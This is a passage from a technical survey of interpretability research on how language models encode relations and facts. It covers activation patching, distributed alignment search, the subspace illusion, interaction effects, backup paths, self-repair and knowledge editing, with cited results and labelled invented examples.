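Todd and colleagues also tested whether a vector separates into parts. They took the vector for "capital of the first country in a list", subtracted the one for "copy the first item" and added the one for "copy the last item", which should produce a vector for "capital of the last country". The new vector gave the right answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent when GPT-J was given ten examples of that task. The same arithmetic worked only 6 percent of the time for translating the last word into French.

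Because step 4 averages over tasks, every relation uses the same heads, and only the content of their outputs differs. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) likewise ranks heads by their average over 37 tasks. Averaging favors heads that take part in many tasks and could miss one that matters for a single relation. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) selects heads separately for each relation, in models that process both images and text, including Qwen3-VL-4B. Accuracy peaked with 6 to 12 heads, and adding less influential heads lowered it.

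### Heads that add their contributions

Function vectors treat the chosen heads as one unit. *Summing Up the Facts*, which mainly studies Pythia-2.8b, instead divides heads by where their information comes from. A head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, and the conversion from the residual stream to logits is nearly linear, so one can calculate how much each head adds directly to the answer's logit and how much of that comes from the subject's tokens and from the relation's. A head is a subject head for a given relation if the subject's tokens contribute more than ten times as much as the relation's. A relation head has the opposite ratio, and most other heads are mixed.

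Subject heads retrieve attributes of the subject even when the prompt asks for something else. One of them still promotes "basketball" when the prompt asks for Michael Jordan's country. Relation heads promote many possible answers to the relation, such as a range of countries, with little regard to the subject. Mixed heads do both, and MLPs also promote answers that suit the relation. The correct answer wins because it receives support from both sides. In an invented example for "The Colosseum is in the country of", the contributions to three logits might be:

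| Source | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The two groups pick out Italy only when summed. On this account, part of the relation's effect is to favor a type of answer, which would explain why the capitals vector decodes to a list of capitals.

However, adding two such lists can't be the whole explanation, because for Australia the sum alone could not distinguish Canberra from Sydney. Retrieval from the subject must somehow depend on the relation. The study's findings are compatible with this, since mixed heads favor the correct answer and the relation can affect how strongly a subject head attends to the subject.

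The study tested relation heads causally by patching them, and performance did not fall on average, which supports the claim that their output does not depend on the subject. The classification measures only direct contributions to the logits and misses interaction effects between heads, and the ratio of ten is a convention. Popovič and Färber still treated additive recall as part of the current account in 2026, but preliminary results suggest that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject.

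Popovič and Färber reached their accuracy of about 90 percent by training relation probes on the contributions of individual heads just before the model generates the object. They used four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and five examples of each relation. Probes on the complete state at the same point reached 75.1 to 86.8 percent, so separating the heads makes the relation easier to read. Accuracy fell to about 65 percent when the probes were given only what each head took from the subject's last token. Most of the readable information about the relation therefore comes from elsewhere in the prompt.

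These results concern decoding. Popovič and Färber can trace a prediction to particular heads and words, but they say this explains the probe's decision, not the model's computation. They also found that relations with a wide range of possible answers are harder to classify. Such relations are also harder to fit with an LRE.

### Neurons and sparse features

A narrower hypothesis is that single neurons respond to a relation regardless of its subject. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-2 models in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*. They selected neurons statistically and switched them off. If the neurons are specific to "capital of", the model should fail to recall capitals but still recall facts involving other relations.

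They found neurons that partly behave this way. Switching off more of them made the model lose more of the relation's facts. But some neurons served several relations, including relations with little in common, and switching off the neurons for one relation sometimes improved the model's answers about another. The neurons are therefore relation-specific only to a degree. The test also shows only that the model needs these neurons, not that they are enough to make it apply the relation.

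A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which is a reason to look for features that don't correspond to individual neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Diera and Scherp used existing sparse autoencoders to study synonyms, opposites, more general terms ("dog" to "animal") and more specific terms ("dog" to "beagle").

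For each relation in Llama 3.1 8B, 256 of 32,768 features were selected. Adding these features to sentences about unrelated words increased the share that a probe assigned to the relation by 66 to 79 percentage points. Removing them from sentences that expressed the relation changed the probe's label from right to wrong in 24 to 62 percent of cases. Random features had less than a tenth of the effect. In the smaller models, GPT-2 and Pythia-70M, the effects were weak or unstable.

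The test is partly circular because Diera and Scherp chose the features that a probe weighted most heavily, then measured how much changing them shifted a probe's output. The effect also depended on wording. In a sentence pattern that the probe had not seen in training, adding features shifted its output in 48 percent of cases on average, down from 72 percent. The strong result for Llama 3.1 shows that a small set of features can control a probe's output, but it doesn't show that changing those features would change the model's next word.

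### Learning which subspace to swap

All of these methods choose the components or features first and test their effect afterward. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the effect itself to find the part to swap. The researcher picks a location, such as the final token's state at one layer, and assumes that the relation occupies a few directions there. These directions form a subspace. The patch replaces only the donor's values along them:

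patched state = receiver state + P(donor state − receiver state)

P is a matrix that keeps the part of a vector inside the subspace and discards the rest. Training adjusts P while the language model's own parameters stay fixed. For a relation, the donor and receiver could again be the prompts about Japan's language and France's capital. Training then looks for the subspace that most often makes the model answer "French". The researcher tests the finished subspace on new prompts and counts how often the model gives the predicted answer. (Researchers also look for subspaces that bind together facts stated in the prompt.)

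Distributed alignment search (DAS) can find a relation that is spread over many neurons and mixed with other information, and replace it without changing the rest of the receiver's state. But training can select any subspace that produces the right answer, even one the model doesn't normally use.

### The subspace illusion

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed how a swap can succeed in a part of the network that normally plays no role. In an example adapted from their toy network, one component holds two numbers, h₁ and h₂. In natural prompts, h₁ is always +1 for "capital of" and −1 for "language of", but later layers don't use it. The number h₂ is always 0, but changing it would affect later layers. Information about the relation reaches the output by another route, as a number r. The model gives a capital if r + 2h₂ is positive and a language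 if it is negative.

The receiver asks for a capital and the donor for a language:

| State | h₁ | h₂ | r | r + 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver, unchanged | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Donor | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Receiver with donor's h₁ | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Receiver with donor's h₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Receiver with both | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Receiver patched along the diagonal | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Swapping either number, or both, has no effect. Along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2, the receiver's value is 1/√2 and the donor's is −1/√2, a difference of −√2. Adding −√2 · v to (1, 0) gives (0, −1). The difference in h₁, which doesn't affect the answer, has now changed h₂, which does. The model switches its answer to a language, even though the component had no part in the original answer.

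Makelov and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about John and Mary. They used DAS to find one direction in the MLP of layer 8 that seemed to encode the order of the names, and measured how much the model's preference for the right name fell when they swapped it.

| Part swapped | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% |
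| The same direction without its ineffective part | 13.5% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its ineffective part | 127.5% |

Intervening on the whole MLP had slightly the opposite of the intended effect, but intervening on one direction inside it removed almost half of the preference. Most of this reduction disappeared after removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output. The effect in the residual stream remained under the same test, so DAS can also find directions that the model actually uses.

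MLPs are especially prone to the illusion. This MLP has 3,072 internal values but outputs only 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its internal state have no effect on the output. A search can easily find a direction in those dimensions that varies with the relation and combine it with a dormant direction. Makelov and colleagues expect such combined directions in most MLP layers between two components that exchange the information.

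They found the same problem in factual recall, where it also bears on editing. Let h be the MLP's internal state for a subject, W_out the matrix that turns h into the MLP's output, and c the distance the patch moves h along v. The patch then adds c · W_out v to the output. The following change to the parameters adds exactly the same amount for that subject:

new W_out = W_out + c · (W_out v) hᵀ / ‖h‖²

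This is a rank-one edit, like those Meng and colleagues use to rewrite facts. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant direction in a layer that never held the fact. Makelov and colleagues suggest that this explains the finding in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that locating a fact does not show which layer to edit.

Researchers disagree about what counts as an illusion. Makelov and colleagues point out that in their toy network the distinction depends on the choice of axes, since rotating them can turn the "illusory" direction into the one that carries the signal, but that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix values from different components. In a reply published in 2024, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that even intuitive explanations can meet the definition of an illusion, and that the cases found in practice come from how Makelov and colleagues trained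 and evaluated their directions. Both sides could accept two practical checks. If swapping a whole component does nothing, a strong effect from one direction inside it needs an explanation. Removing the ineffective part of the direction should also leave most of the effect intact.

### States the model would never produce

The patched state (0, −1) in the example never occurs in a natural prompt. In the name experiment, the patch likewise pushed the MLP's output well outside its usual range. Interventions that don't use learned subspaces, such as adding a function vector, switching off neurons or combining parts of two states, can also create states the model would not reach by itself, and its behavior in those states may not show how it normally works.

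Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that common interventions often move states away from their natural distribution. This shift is harmless if it is in directions that later layers ignore, but it can produce a convincing, misleading result if it activates a pathway the model doesn't normally use. They propose adding a training term that keeps patched states closer to natural ones.

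Distance from natural states can't separate harmless changes from misleading ones, because a large harmless change may lie further away than a small misleading one. For a relation, a researcher can make a more direct comparison. After patching "language of" into the prompt about the capital of France, they can run "The language of France is" and compare the activity in the later layers. If the answers match but the activity is very different, that would suggest the patch has activated a different pathway.

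### Maps that can fit anything

DAS looks for directions, so it considers only linear ways of dividing a state. A relation might have a nonlinear code, which a more flexible map could capture. However, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can match any neural network to any algorithm. In one experiment, such maps reached a perfect score on the task with John and Mary in language models with random parameters, even though those models cannot do the task.

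For example, twenty countries and five relations give 100 prompts, each with its own final-token state. A flexible map can learn to label each state with its country and relation, exchange the relation labels, and return the stored state for the new pair. Every swap then gives the right answer, but it is the map that separates relation from subject, and the model may not represent them separately.

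The usual response is to require a linear map, which removes much of this freedom. This assumes that the model encodes relations linearly, and Sutter and colleagues argue that causal tests are uninformative without some assumption of that kind. Linearity is still not enough by itself. A state with 4,096 numbers has far more dimensions than the example has prompts, so even a linear map could fit those prompts by accident, and the subspace illusion can arise in a single direction.

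Testing the map on countries left out of its training guards against a memorized table. Training the same kind of map on a copy of the model with random parameters measures how much of the score the map can achieve without learned knowledge. If the copy scores nearly as well, the swap is not evidence that the trained model represents "capital of" separately.

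## Interactions and backup paths that distort single-site results

Most patching experiments change one site and let the rest of the model run as usual. The result therefore also depends on what the rest of the model does, and it can misstate how much a head, neuron or direction matters even when it is the right one. Suppose a researcher corrupts the final token's state halfway through the model, and the model still answers "Paris". A single patch cannot show whether that state held nothing about capitals or whether later layers read the word "capital" again from earlier in the prompt.

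### The interaction effect

Noising and denoising often give the same component different scores. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, work out what the difference means. They compare four runs, in which the component is either clean or corrupted and so is the rest of the model. With Y as the measured output, they define three quantities:

pure indirect effect = Y(only the component clean) − Y(everything corrupted)

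natural indirect effect = Y(everything clean) − Y(only the component corrupted)

interaction effect = natural indirect effect − pure indirect effect

Denoising measures the pure indirect effect, and noising measures the natural one. (The names vary. Judea Pearl, who introduced the natural indirect effect, used that name for what Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the pure effect.)

In an invented case, Y is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "French":

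| Component | Rest of the model | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 4 |
| Clean | Corrupted | 1 |
| Corrupted | Clean | 3.5 |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | 0 |

The pure indirect effect is 1 − 0 = 1 and the natural indirect effect is 4 − 3.5 = 0.5, so the interaction effect is −0.5. The component's effect is twice as large when the rest of the model is corrupted, perhaps because the clean model has another source for part of what the component supplies. The total gap of 4 equals the component's pure effect (1) plus the effect of everything else without it (3.5) plus the interaction (−0.5). A positive interaction would mean the component contributes more when the rest of the model is clean.

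Interactions arise because the residual stream carries information past every component, and later layers combine that information with the component's output in nonlinear ways. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

interaction effect = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses it, and H is an average of the second derivatives of Y. The interaction is zero if either change is zero or if the later layers act linearly, and it tends to be small when the two prompts produce similar states.

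### How much the choice of effect changes the ranking of heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all of a model's attention heads by each of the two effects and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the heads are in the same order in both, and 0 means the rankings have no relationship.

| Task | Rank correlation in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|
| Matching a verb to a singular or plural subject | 0.996 |
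| John and Mary, with the two names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Completing a span of years with a later year | 0.513 |
| John and Mary, with unrelated names | 0.509 |

In larger GPT-2 models, the correlation fell as low as 0.15 for the sentences with unrelated names and 0.10 for the years. None of these tasks is fact recall, so the table doesn't show how large the problem is for relations. Prompts about the capital and the language of France differ by only one word, like the prompts in the top row, but the interaction depends on how far the hidden states move, not on how many words change.

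Noising and denoising each underrate some heads. With unrelated names, the main name mover in GPT-2 small ranked first by denoising, with a pure indirect effect of 2.575, but twelfth by noising, with a natural indirect effect of 0.294. Noising understates its effect because other heads also promote the correct name. Denoising showed almost no effect for nine heads that help the model detect the repeated name, because their output is useful only if later heads are also processing the clean sentence. Noising ranked all nine among the top 26 of the model's 144 heads.

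A head's interaction effect does not show which heads it interacts with. Four heads that can back up the name movers had negative interactions, as expected of duplicates, but for three of them, ablating the name movers (replacing their outputs with corrupted ones) changed the head's effect by at most 0.02. Another backup head had a much weaker interaction with the rest of the model, but its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were ablated, a dependence that only patching the heads together revealed.

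The same happened with MLPs in the task about years. Ablating the MLP in layer 1 lowered the logit difference by 0.374, and ablating the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, more than the sum of 0.891, so each partly compensates for the loss of the other. Ablating more components can also have a smaller effect. In the sentences with unrelated names, ablating the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68.

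### What single-site patching cannot distinguish

It might seem possible to infer such joint effects from enough single patches. Kadu and colleagues show why this generally fails. Suppose that component A feeds component B, and describe their outputs by one number each, a and b. Patching A alone lets B recompute. If the connection is linear, the pair then moves along a line b = ma + c. Patching B alone leaves A at its clean value a₀, so the pair moves along the line a = a₀. Single-site experiments visit these two lines and nothing else, so they cannot detect any term that is zero on both, such as

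(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

In a simple hypothetical case, components A and B have values a and b, both 0 in the clean run, and A does not influence B. A model that computes a + b and one that computes a + b + 5ab give identical results whenever only one component changes. If both values change to 1, the first model outputs 2 and the second outputs 7.

Kadu and colleagues also calculate how much goes undetected if the possible mechanisms are polynomials of degree three or less. With two components, a and b, such a polynomial has ten coefficients, for 1, a, b, a², ab, b², a³, a²b, ab² and b³. Along one line it reduces to a cubic in a single variable, which has four coefficients. Two lines give eight, but both include the value at the clean state, where they cross, so only seven are independent. This leaves three of the ten dimensions, or 30 percent, undetermined.

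With five components, there are 56 coefficients. Five lines through the same clean state provide 5 × 3 + 1 = 16 independent pieces of information, leaving 40 of the 56 dimensions (71.4 percent) undetermined. This percentage is a share of the possible explanations in an idealized network with linear connections, not the chance that a published result is wrong.

Real connections are not exactly linear, so the results of single patches in trained models deviate slightly from the lines. In practice, single-site patching gives weak evidence of an interaction more often than no evidence. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, it always detected some trace of a cubic mechanism. But in 171 of those runs, the interaction predicted from the connection showed up more than ten times as strongly (in mean square) when the researchers patched both components together.

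### Does a measured effect carry over?

The direct solution is to run the missing combinations. Kadu and colleagues define a transport contrast, which tests whether B's effect stays the same after A has changed:

T = Y(A and B changed) − Y(only A changed) − Y(only B changed) + Y(neither changed)

In the run where only A changes, the researcher has to hold B at its clean output, because otherwise B would recompute its output. T is zero if B's effect is the same whether or not A is changed.

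A test of this in GPT-2 small used the sentences about John and Mary. B was a name mover, and A was one of the heads that normally steer name movers away from the repeated name. Across 31 runs on three prompts, changing A altered B's effect by a median of 2.62 percent of its typical size. Individual combinations deviated more, with a median worst case of 17.4 percent. A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts also found small contrasts. The comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of their contrasts were too close to numerical noise.

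The result supports adding the two heads' effects only when their outputs are fixed. Fixing B's output removes the main way A influences it, which is by changing where B attends. Vaidyanathan and colleagues let later heads recompute and found much stronger dependence. Ablating one of the steering heads halved the harm done by a head that suppresses the correct name, from 1.25 to 0.62. The two results involve different heads, so they are not directly comparable, but how much B's effect depends on A clearly varies with whether B is recomputed.

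Kadu and colleagues also fitted a cubic polynomial to predict the contrasts from single patches. Its typical error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for predicting zero every time. At least in this setting, single patches could not replace patching both heads.

### Several routes to the same fact

A version of this problem also occurs in fact recall. Hochman and colleagues looked for the smallest set of layers that has to process a subject before the model can answer. They used two patching operations and, for each of two models, 2,000 prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

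The first operation, lock, copies the subject's state after one layer into all higher layers, which stops any further processing of the subject. The earliest layer at which the model still answers "German" is where the subject's state needs no further processing. The other operation, isolate, sends the subject through only a chosen set of layers, with the output of each going straight into the next. At the skipped layers, the model gets the states of another subject, such as Bill Gates, for whom the answer would be "English".

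Hochman and colleagues' search starts from the subject's initial vector and repeatedly makes the longest jump that preserves the right answer. In their illustration, jumping to layer 5 produces the wrong answer, "English", so the search falls back to layer 4, from which it can jump to layer 8. They call the result a path. To find an alternative path, they repeat the search but allow it to end deeper in the model.

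| Result | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average layer at which locking preserves the answer | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average end layer of alternative paths | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Failures when only the main path's end state is correct | 44.5% | 56.1% |

Most main paths needed several layers, so the model usually did not retrieve the fact in a single layer. The alternative paths were longer and deeper. An alternative path only has to differ from the main one, so the two may share layers. For about a third of prompts, joining the start of one path to the end of the other also produced the right answer.

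The last row of the table comes from putting the end state into all later layers and the other subject's states into all earlier ones. Replacing the end state and everything after it with the other subject's states changed the answer in at least 94 percent of cases, so the end state was almost always necessary, but it was often not enough. Hochman and colleagues conclude that the model also uses the subject's earlier states, which other tokens can read through attention.

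Interference could explain some of these failures. Locking uses the same end state and works by definition, differing only in that its earlier states belong to the right subject. Those states may supply something the model needs, or Bill Gates's states may interfere with the answer. The team also copied the end state into every layer, so that no wrong subject remained, and the answer still failed in 37.0 percent of cases for Llama and 62.7 percent for Qwen. Interference therefore probably does not explain all the failures, although a state from layer 5 or 8 does not normally occur in the first layers, and putting it there may itself have caused some of them.

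The other subject's states had less influence on the search. When Hochman and colleagues filled the skipped layers with the right subject's most recent state instead, path lengths hardly changed. But alternative paths ended about three to four layers deeper, so their exact location depends on which states fill the skipped layers.

Because the search is greedy, it can miss paths, so the true number may be higher. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the model ever uses the deeper paths in a normal run. The paths describe how the model processes the subject while the relation stays in the prompt, so they don't show whether the model has similar backup paths for the relation. A broad relation such as "continent" sometimes needed fewer layers than "headquarters", but the order varied between models.

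### Self-repair after an ablation

Those experiments force the model to use another route. Earlier work had found that when a researcher disables a component, later layers also change their contributions without being forced to. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, using 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one layer's output at the final token with the same layer's output from other prompts, then measured how much each later layer added directly to the score of the model's original answer.

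Disabling one attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost score. The balance between attention layers and MLPs shifted with depth, and after an ablation at layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from the MLPs.

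This model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Researchers had suspected that dropout causes models to develop backups. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training might sometimes break components even without dropout, which would favor robustness, but they did not test this.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the work from facts to ordinary text and from whole layers to single heads. Self-repair appeared in several models but was imperfect and noisy, and its strength varied between heads. A few MLP neurons produced much of the effect that McGrath and colleagues had seen in whole MLPs.

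### Repair or a standing counterweight?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that apparent repair comes from components that already oppose the signal in the undamaged model. When a researcher removes the signal, the opposition disappears too. On this account, the word "repair" is misleading because it suggests that a component responds to damage.

In an invented example, one component adds 3 to the correct answer's logit, and a later component subtracts a third of whatever the first one adds, for a total of 3 − 1 = 2. Removing the first component removes both contributions, so the total falls by 2 instead of 3. The drop is smaller only because the later component stops subtracting 1, but it could be mistaken for a backup component becoming active to compensate for the removal.

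To distinguish the two accounts, Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal gradually. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the effect on the verdict. They then moved these neurons in steps from their value for the original statement (a dose λ of 1) to their value for its opposite (−1). If a backup switches on when the signal is lost, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. A counterweight should instead follow a straight line:

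contribution = own effect + γλ, with γ below zero

The straight line fitted well. Lines fitted to the contributions at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted those at 0.5 and −0.5 with a median error of 9 percent of each component's range. Of the 81 neurons and other directions tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that could be tested on the sentences about John and Mary followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

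This fits the late MLPs in Chinchilla, which lowered the answer's score less when the answer was less strongly promoted. It also fits one backup head studied by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, which suppressed the correct name in the intact model (−0.36) and promoted it once the name movers were removed (+0.24). But Ahmad and colleagues selected the 81 directions because they promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", and tested only one kind of judgment at one token. Their account may explain much, but not all, of what others called repair.

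Another proposed explanation is normalization. Models rescale the final state before predicting a word, so removing a large contribution can magnify those that remain. Ahmad and colleagues found that normalization explained at most 4.5 percent of the response in the cases they checked. However, they swapped a signal for its opposite, which may not shrink the state as deleting it would, so their figure may not apply to deletion.

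Counterweights do not easily explain the alternative paths for facts. In those experiments, deeper layers produced "German" from Angela Merkel's initial vector even though the layers in between held the states of Bill Gates. Removing a counterweight could not have supplied Merkel's nationality. Redundancy and counterweights probably both exist, and either can make a single ablation understate what the ablated component normally contributes.

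### Why the located site may not be the best place to edit

If a fact has several routes through the model, finding one of them may not help someone change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, using causal tracing to locate each fact and ROME, the rank-one editing method of Meng and colleagues, to rewrite it. At layer 6, the usual layer for such edits in GPT-J, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

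ROME's average success was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation left to explain. That cannot be the only reason tracing explained so little. The study also tested three other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

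The study's explanation is that many layers could store a fact, so an edit at one layer can override what others have added. It also suggests that tracing shows where a state carries the fact, while editing shows where a change has the most effect. Hochman and colleagues propose that an edit interrupts a necessary step. If so, edits should succeed more often at layers on a fact's path than at layers the path skips, but they did not test this. ROME succeeds at almost every layer, which seems to fit overriding better than interruption. The subspace illusion is another possible explanation.

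Newer results are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compares tracing and editing in two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers with strong tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits continued to work in layers where tracing effects had declined. The LLaDA result does not contradict the GPT-J study, because these correlations compare layers, while the GPT-J study tested whether differences between facts predicted success at a given layer.

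The site that tracing identifies can also depend on the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for such experiments, traced the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location with three phrasings. The peak was at layer 16 for "is in the middle of", layer 12 for "in the city of" and layer 20 for a sentence about the city's most iconic structure. These few examples suggest that a fact should not be assigned to one layer from a single sentence.

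### Stating the assumptions

Several researchers responded to such problems in 2026 by asking for more explicit claims. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list three assumptions behind activation patching:

- The patched components account for every route to the behavior.
- The patch does not activate a route that is normally dormant.
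- The chosen measure reflects the behavior in question.

Backup paths violate one of the assumptions behind single-site results. Lin and Liu want authors to say whether they are making a causal claim, name the strategy that supports it, and list its assumptions. They also want authors to test at least one assumption, or say what finding would count against it, and explain how the conclusion would change if that assumption failed.

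Lin and Liu report that none of 30 papers had a section on these assumptions, but the coders saw only abstracts and basic details, where such a section could not appear. In a smaller audit, one coder also searched the main texts of ten papers and found no dedicated section, although six papers discussed some assumptions. The recommendation is sensible even if the audits are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

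In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that interventions support claims about how an edit affects a measure over a set of prompts. They consider claims about what the model would have done on one particular prompt, under an intervention nobody ran, largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. In a patching study, however, researchers can often run the missing intervention on that prompt, as in the transport contrast.

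### What to patch together and what to report

For a relation, the most useful joint patch combines the final token with the words that express the relation, because both can carry the relation in the early-to-middle layers. For example, the clean prompt could be "Given France, the capital of this one is", with "capital" replaced by "language" in the corrupted prompt. At a chosen layer, the researcher inserts corrupted states into the clean run at "capital", at the final token, at both, and at neither. States at the same layer cannot influence each other, so neither has to be held fixed. Because "France" comes before the relation word, its state is the same in all four runs.

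Suppose that corrupting the final token alone lowers the logit difference by 0.5, corrupting "capital" alone lowers it by 0.3, and corrupting both lowers it by 4. Each position would look almost irrelevant in a single-site experiment, although together they have a large effect. In a case where the joint effect is also small, the words between them may hold another copy of the same information, and the researcher can add those positions to the patch.

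Testing every pair is rarely practical. A prompt with 160 hidden states has 12,720 pairs, before counting larger groups. It makes more sense to start with components that could plausibly duplicate each other, or with those whose noising and denoising scores differ sharply. As with single sites, researchers should choose the pairs using one set of prompts and report effects measured on another.

A report should give the outputs of all four runs, since a single percentage hides the interaction. It should also identify which prompts supplied the replacement states and whether later components could recompute. If it compares single and joint patches, both should cover the same range of changes. Kadu and colleagues initially found that joint patching seemed to constrain some mechanism less well than single-site patching in 105 of 185 runs. However, only their single patches had gone beyond the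 donor's values. When they matched the ranges, the number fell to nine.

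## Facts spread over many tokens and long contexts

Many of the experiments so far depend on single-token isolation, the assumption that a researcher can capture a relation by intervening at one token position. Prompts like "The capital of France is" suit this assumption because the subject and answer are each one token, and the model has to recall the fact instead of finding it in the text. In ordinary text, names, relation phrases and answers often take up several tokens, and the fact may appear in the prompt among many similar ones.

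### Names and relation phrases with several tokens

Copying states position by position requires phrases with equal numbers of tokens, which excludes many relations. Researchers can instead patch only the last token of each phrase, which can attend to the words before it. But if the receiver's phrase is longer, its earlier tokens keep the old relation, and later positions can still attend to them. Researchers can also insert the average of the donor's states over the phrase, but this loses differences between tokens that can matter. When Chen and colleagues replaced subjects with multi-token names, a token-by-token change removed more error than the best single vector.

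The relevant information may also lie in tokens next to the words being studied. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that the token after a person's name also held information linking that person to a country, so they patched both tokens in all their experiments. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, measured a similar effect in Gemma-2-2b. Their prompts listed objects in boxes and then asked which box held one of them, such as the medicine. Blocking attention from the final token to "medicine" in the question, in layers 11 to 16, lowered accuracy from 98 to 37 percent. Blocking attention to the token after "medicine" as well lowered it to 8 percent. Blocking attention to that next token alone lowered accuracy by only one point, so testing it by itself would have missed its role.

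Researchers can patch whole groups of tokens and compare the effects, instead of guessing which single token to patch. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (Song, Paperno and Gatt, 2026) did this with questions about whether one object was to the left or right of another. The models got the scene as an image or a written description, and the corrupted prompt swapped the two objects' positions. Patches worked at the scene's tokens in early to middle layers, at the question's mentions of the objects in middle layers, and at the final token in late layers. With written scenes, patching the objects' names in the description restored the clean answer in up to about 73 percent of prompt pairs in the language models, and up to about 95 percent in the vision-language models built on them.

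With images, patching all the visual tokens restored nearly every answer. Patching only the tokens inside the objects' outlines worked less well, and patching the wider row or column around each object gave results in between. So some information about an object's position seems to lie in parts of the image that don't show the object.

### Circuits that differ by position

Researchers also want to combine results from many prompts, which rarely have the same length. A common solution is to ignore position. Many automatic methods for finding a circuit (the set of components and connections that carries out a task) give each connection one score, summed over all the tokens in the prompt. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) identifies two errors that this causes.

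Adding up a connection's scores across positions can cause cancellation. If a connection scores +5 at the subject and −5 at the relation, its total is zero and the search drops it, although it matters at both positions. Adding up scores can also cause overestimation, where a connection with small scores at many positions outranks one with a large score at a single position. Haklay and colleagues measured both effects in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about John and Mary. Among the top 1 percent of connections, allowing cancellation changed 17.1 percent of the list, and the corresponding figure for overestimation was 17.5 percent. Repeating one method on different subsets of the data changed less than 4 percent of the list.

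Their alternative scores each connection separately at each position. Attention complicates this, because it connects components at different positions. An attention head at position t uses a query from t, and keys and values from t and earlier positions. The query and keys determine how much attention each position gets, and the values are what the head then copies. For each of these vectors, Haklay and colleagues calculate what the head would have output if that vector alone had come from the other prompt. They then estimate the effect as

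effect ≈ (changed head output − original head output) · gradient of m at the head output

where m is the chosen measure of the model's preference, as in attribution patching.

To combine prompts of different lengths, they label spans of tokens by role and call the set of labels a schema. In a sentence about how long something lasted, "war" and "Black Plague" both get the label "subject", although one is longer. For facts, a schema could mark the relation phrase, the subject and the end of the prompt. The score of a connection between two spans is then

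span score = average over prompts of the sum of all token-level scores between the two spans

This aligns scores after the calculation but doesn't align a donor with a receiver, so each token-level score still needs a suitable replacement at the same position. That replacement can come from a prompt with the same structure or from an average over many prompts. A simple sum can also bring back the original errors on a smaller scale, because opposite scores within a span can cancel and a six-token name has more scores to add than a one-token name.

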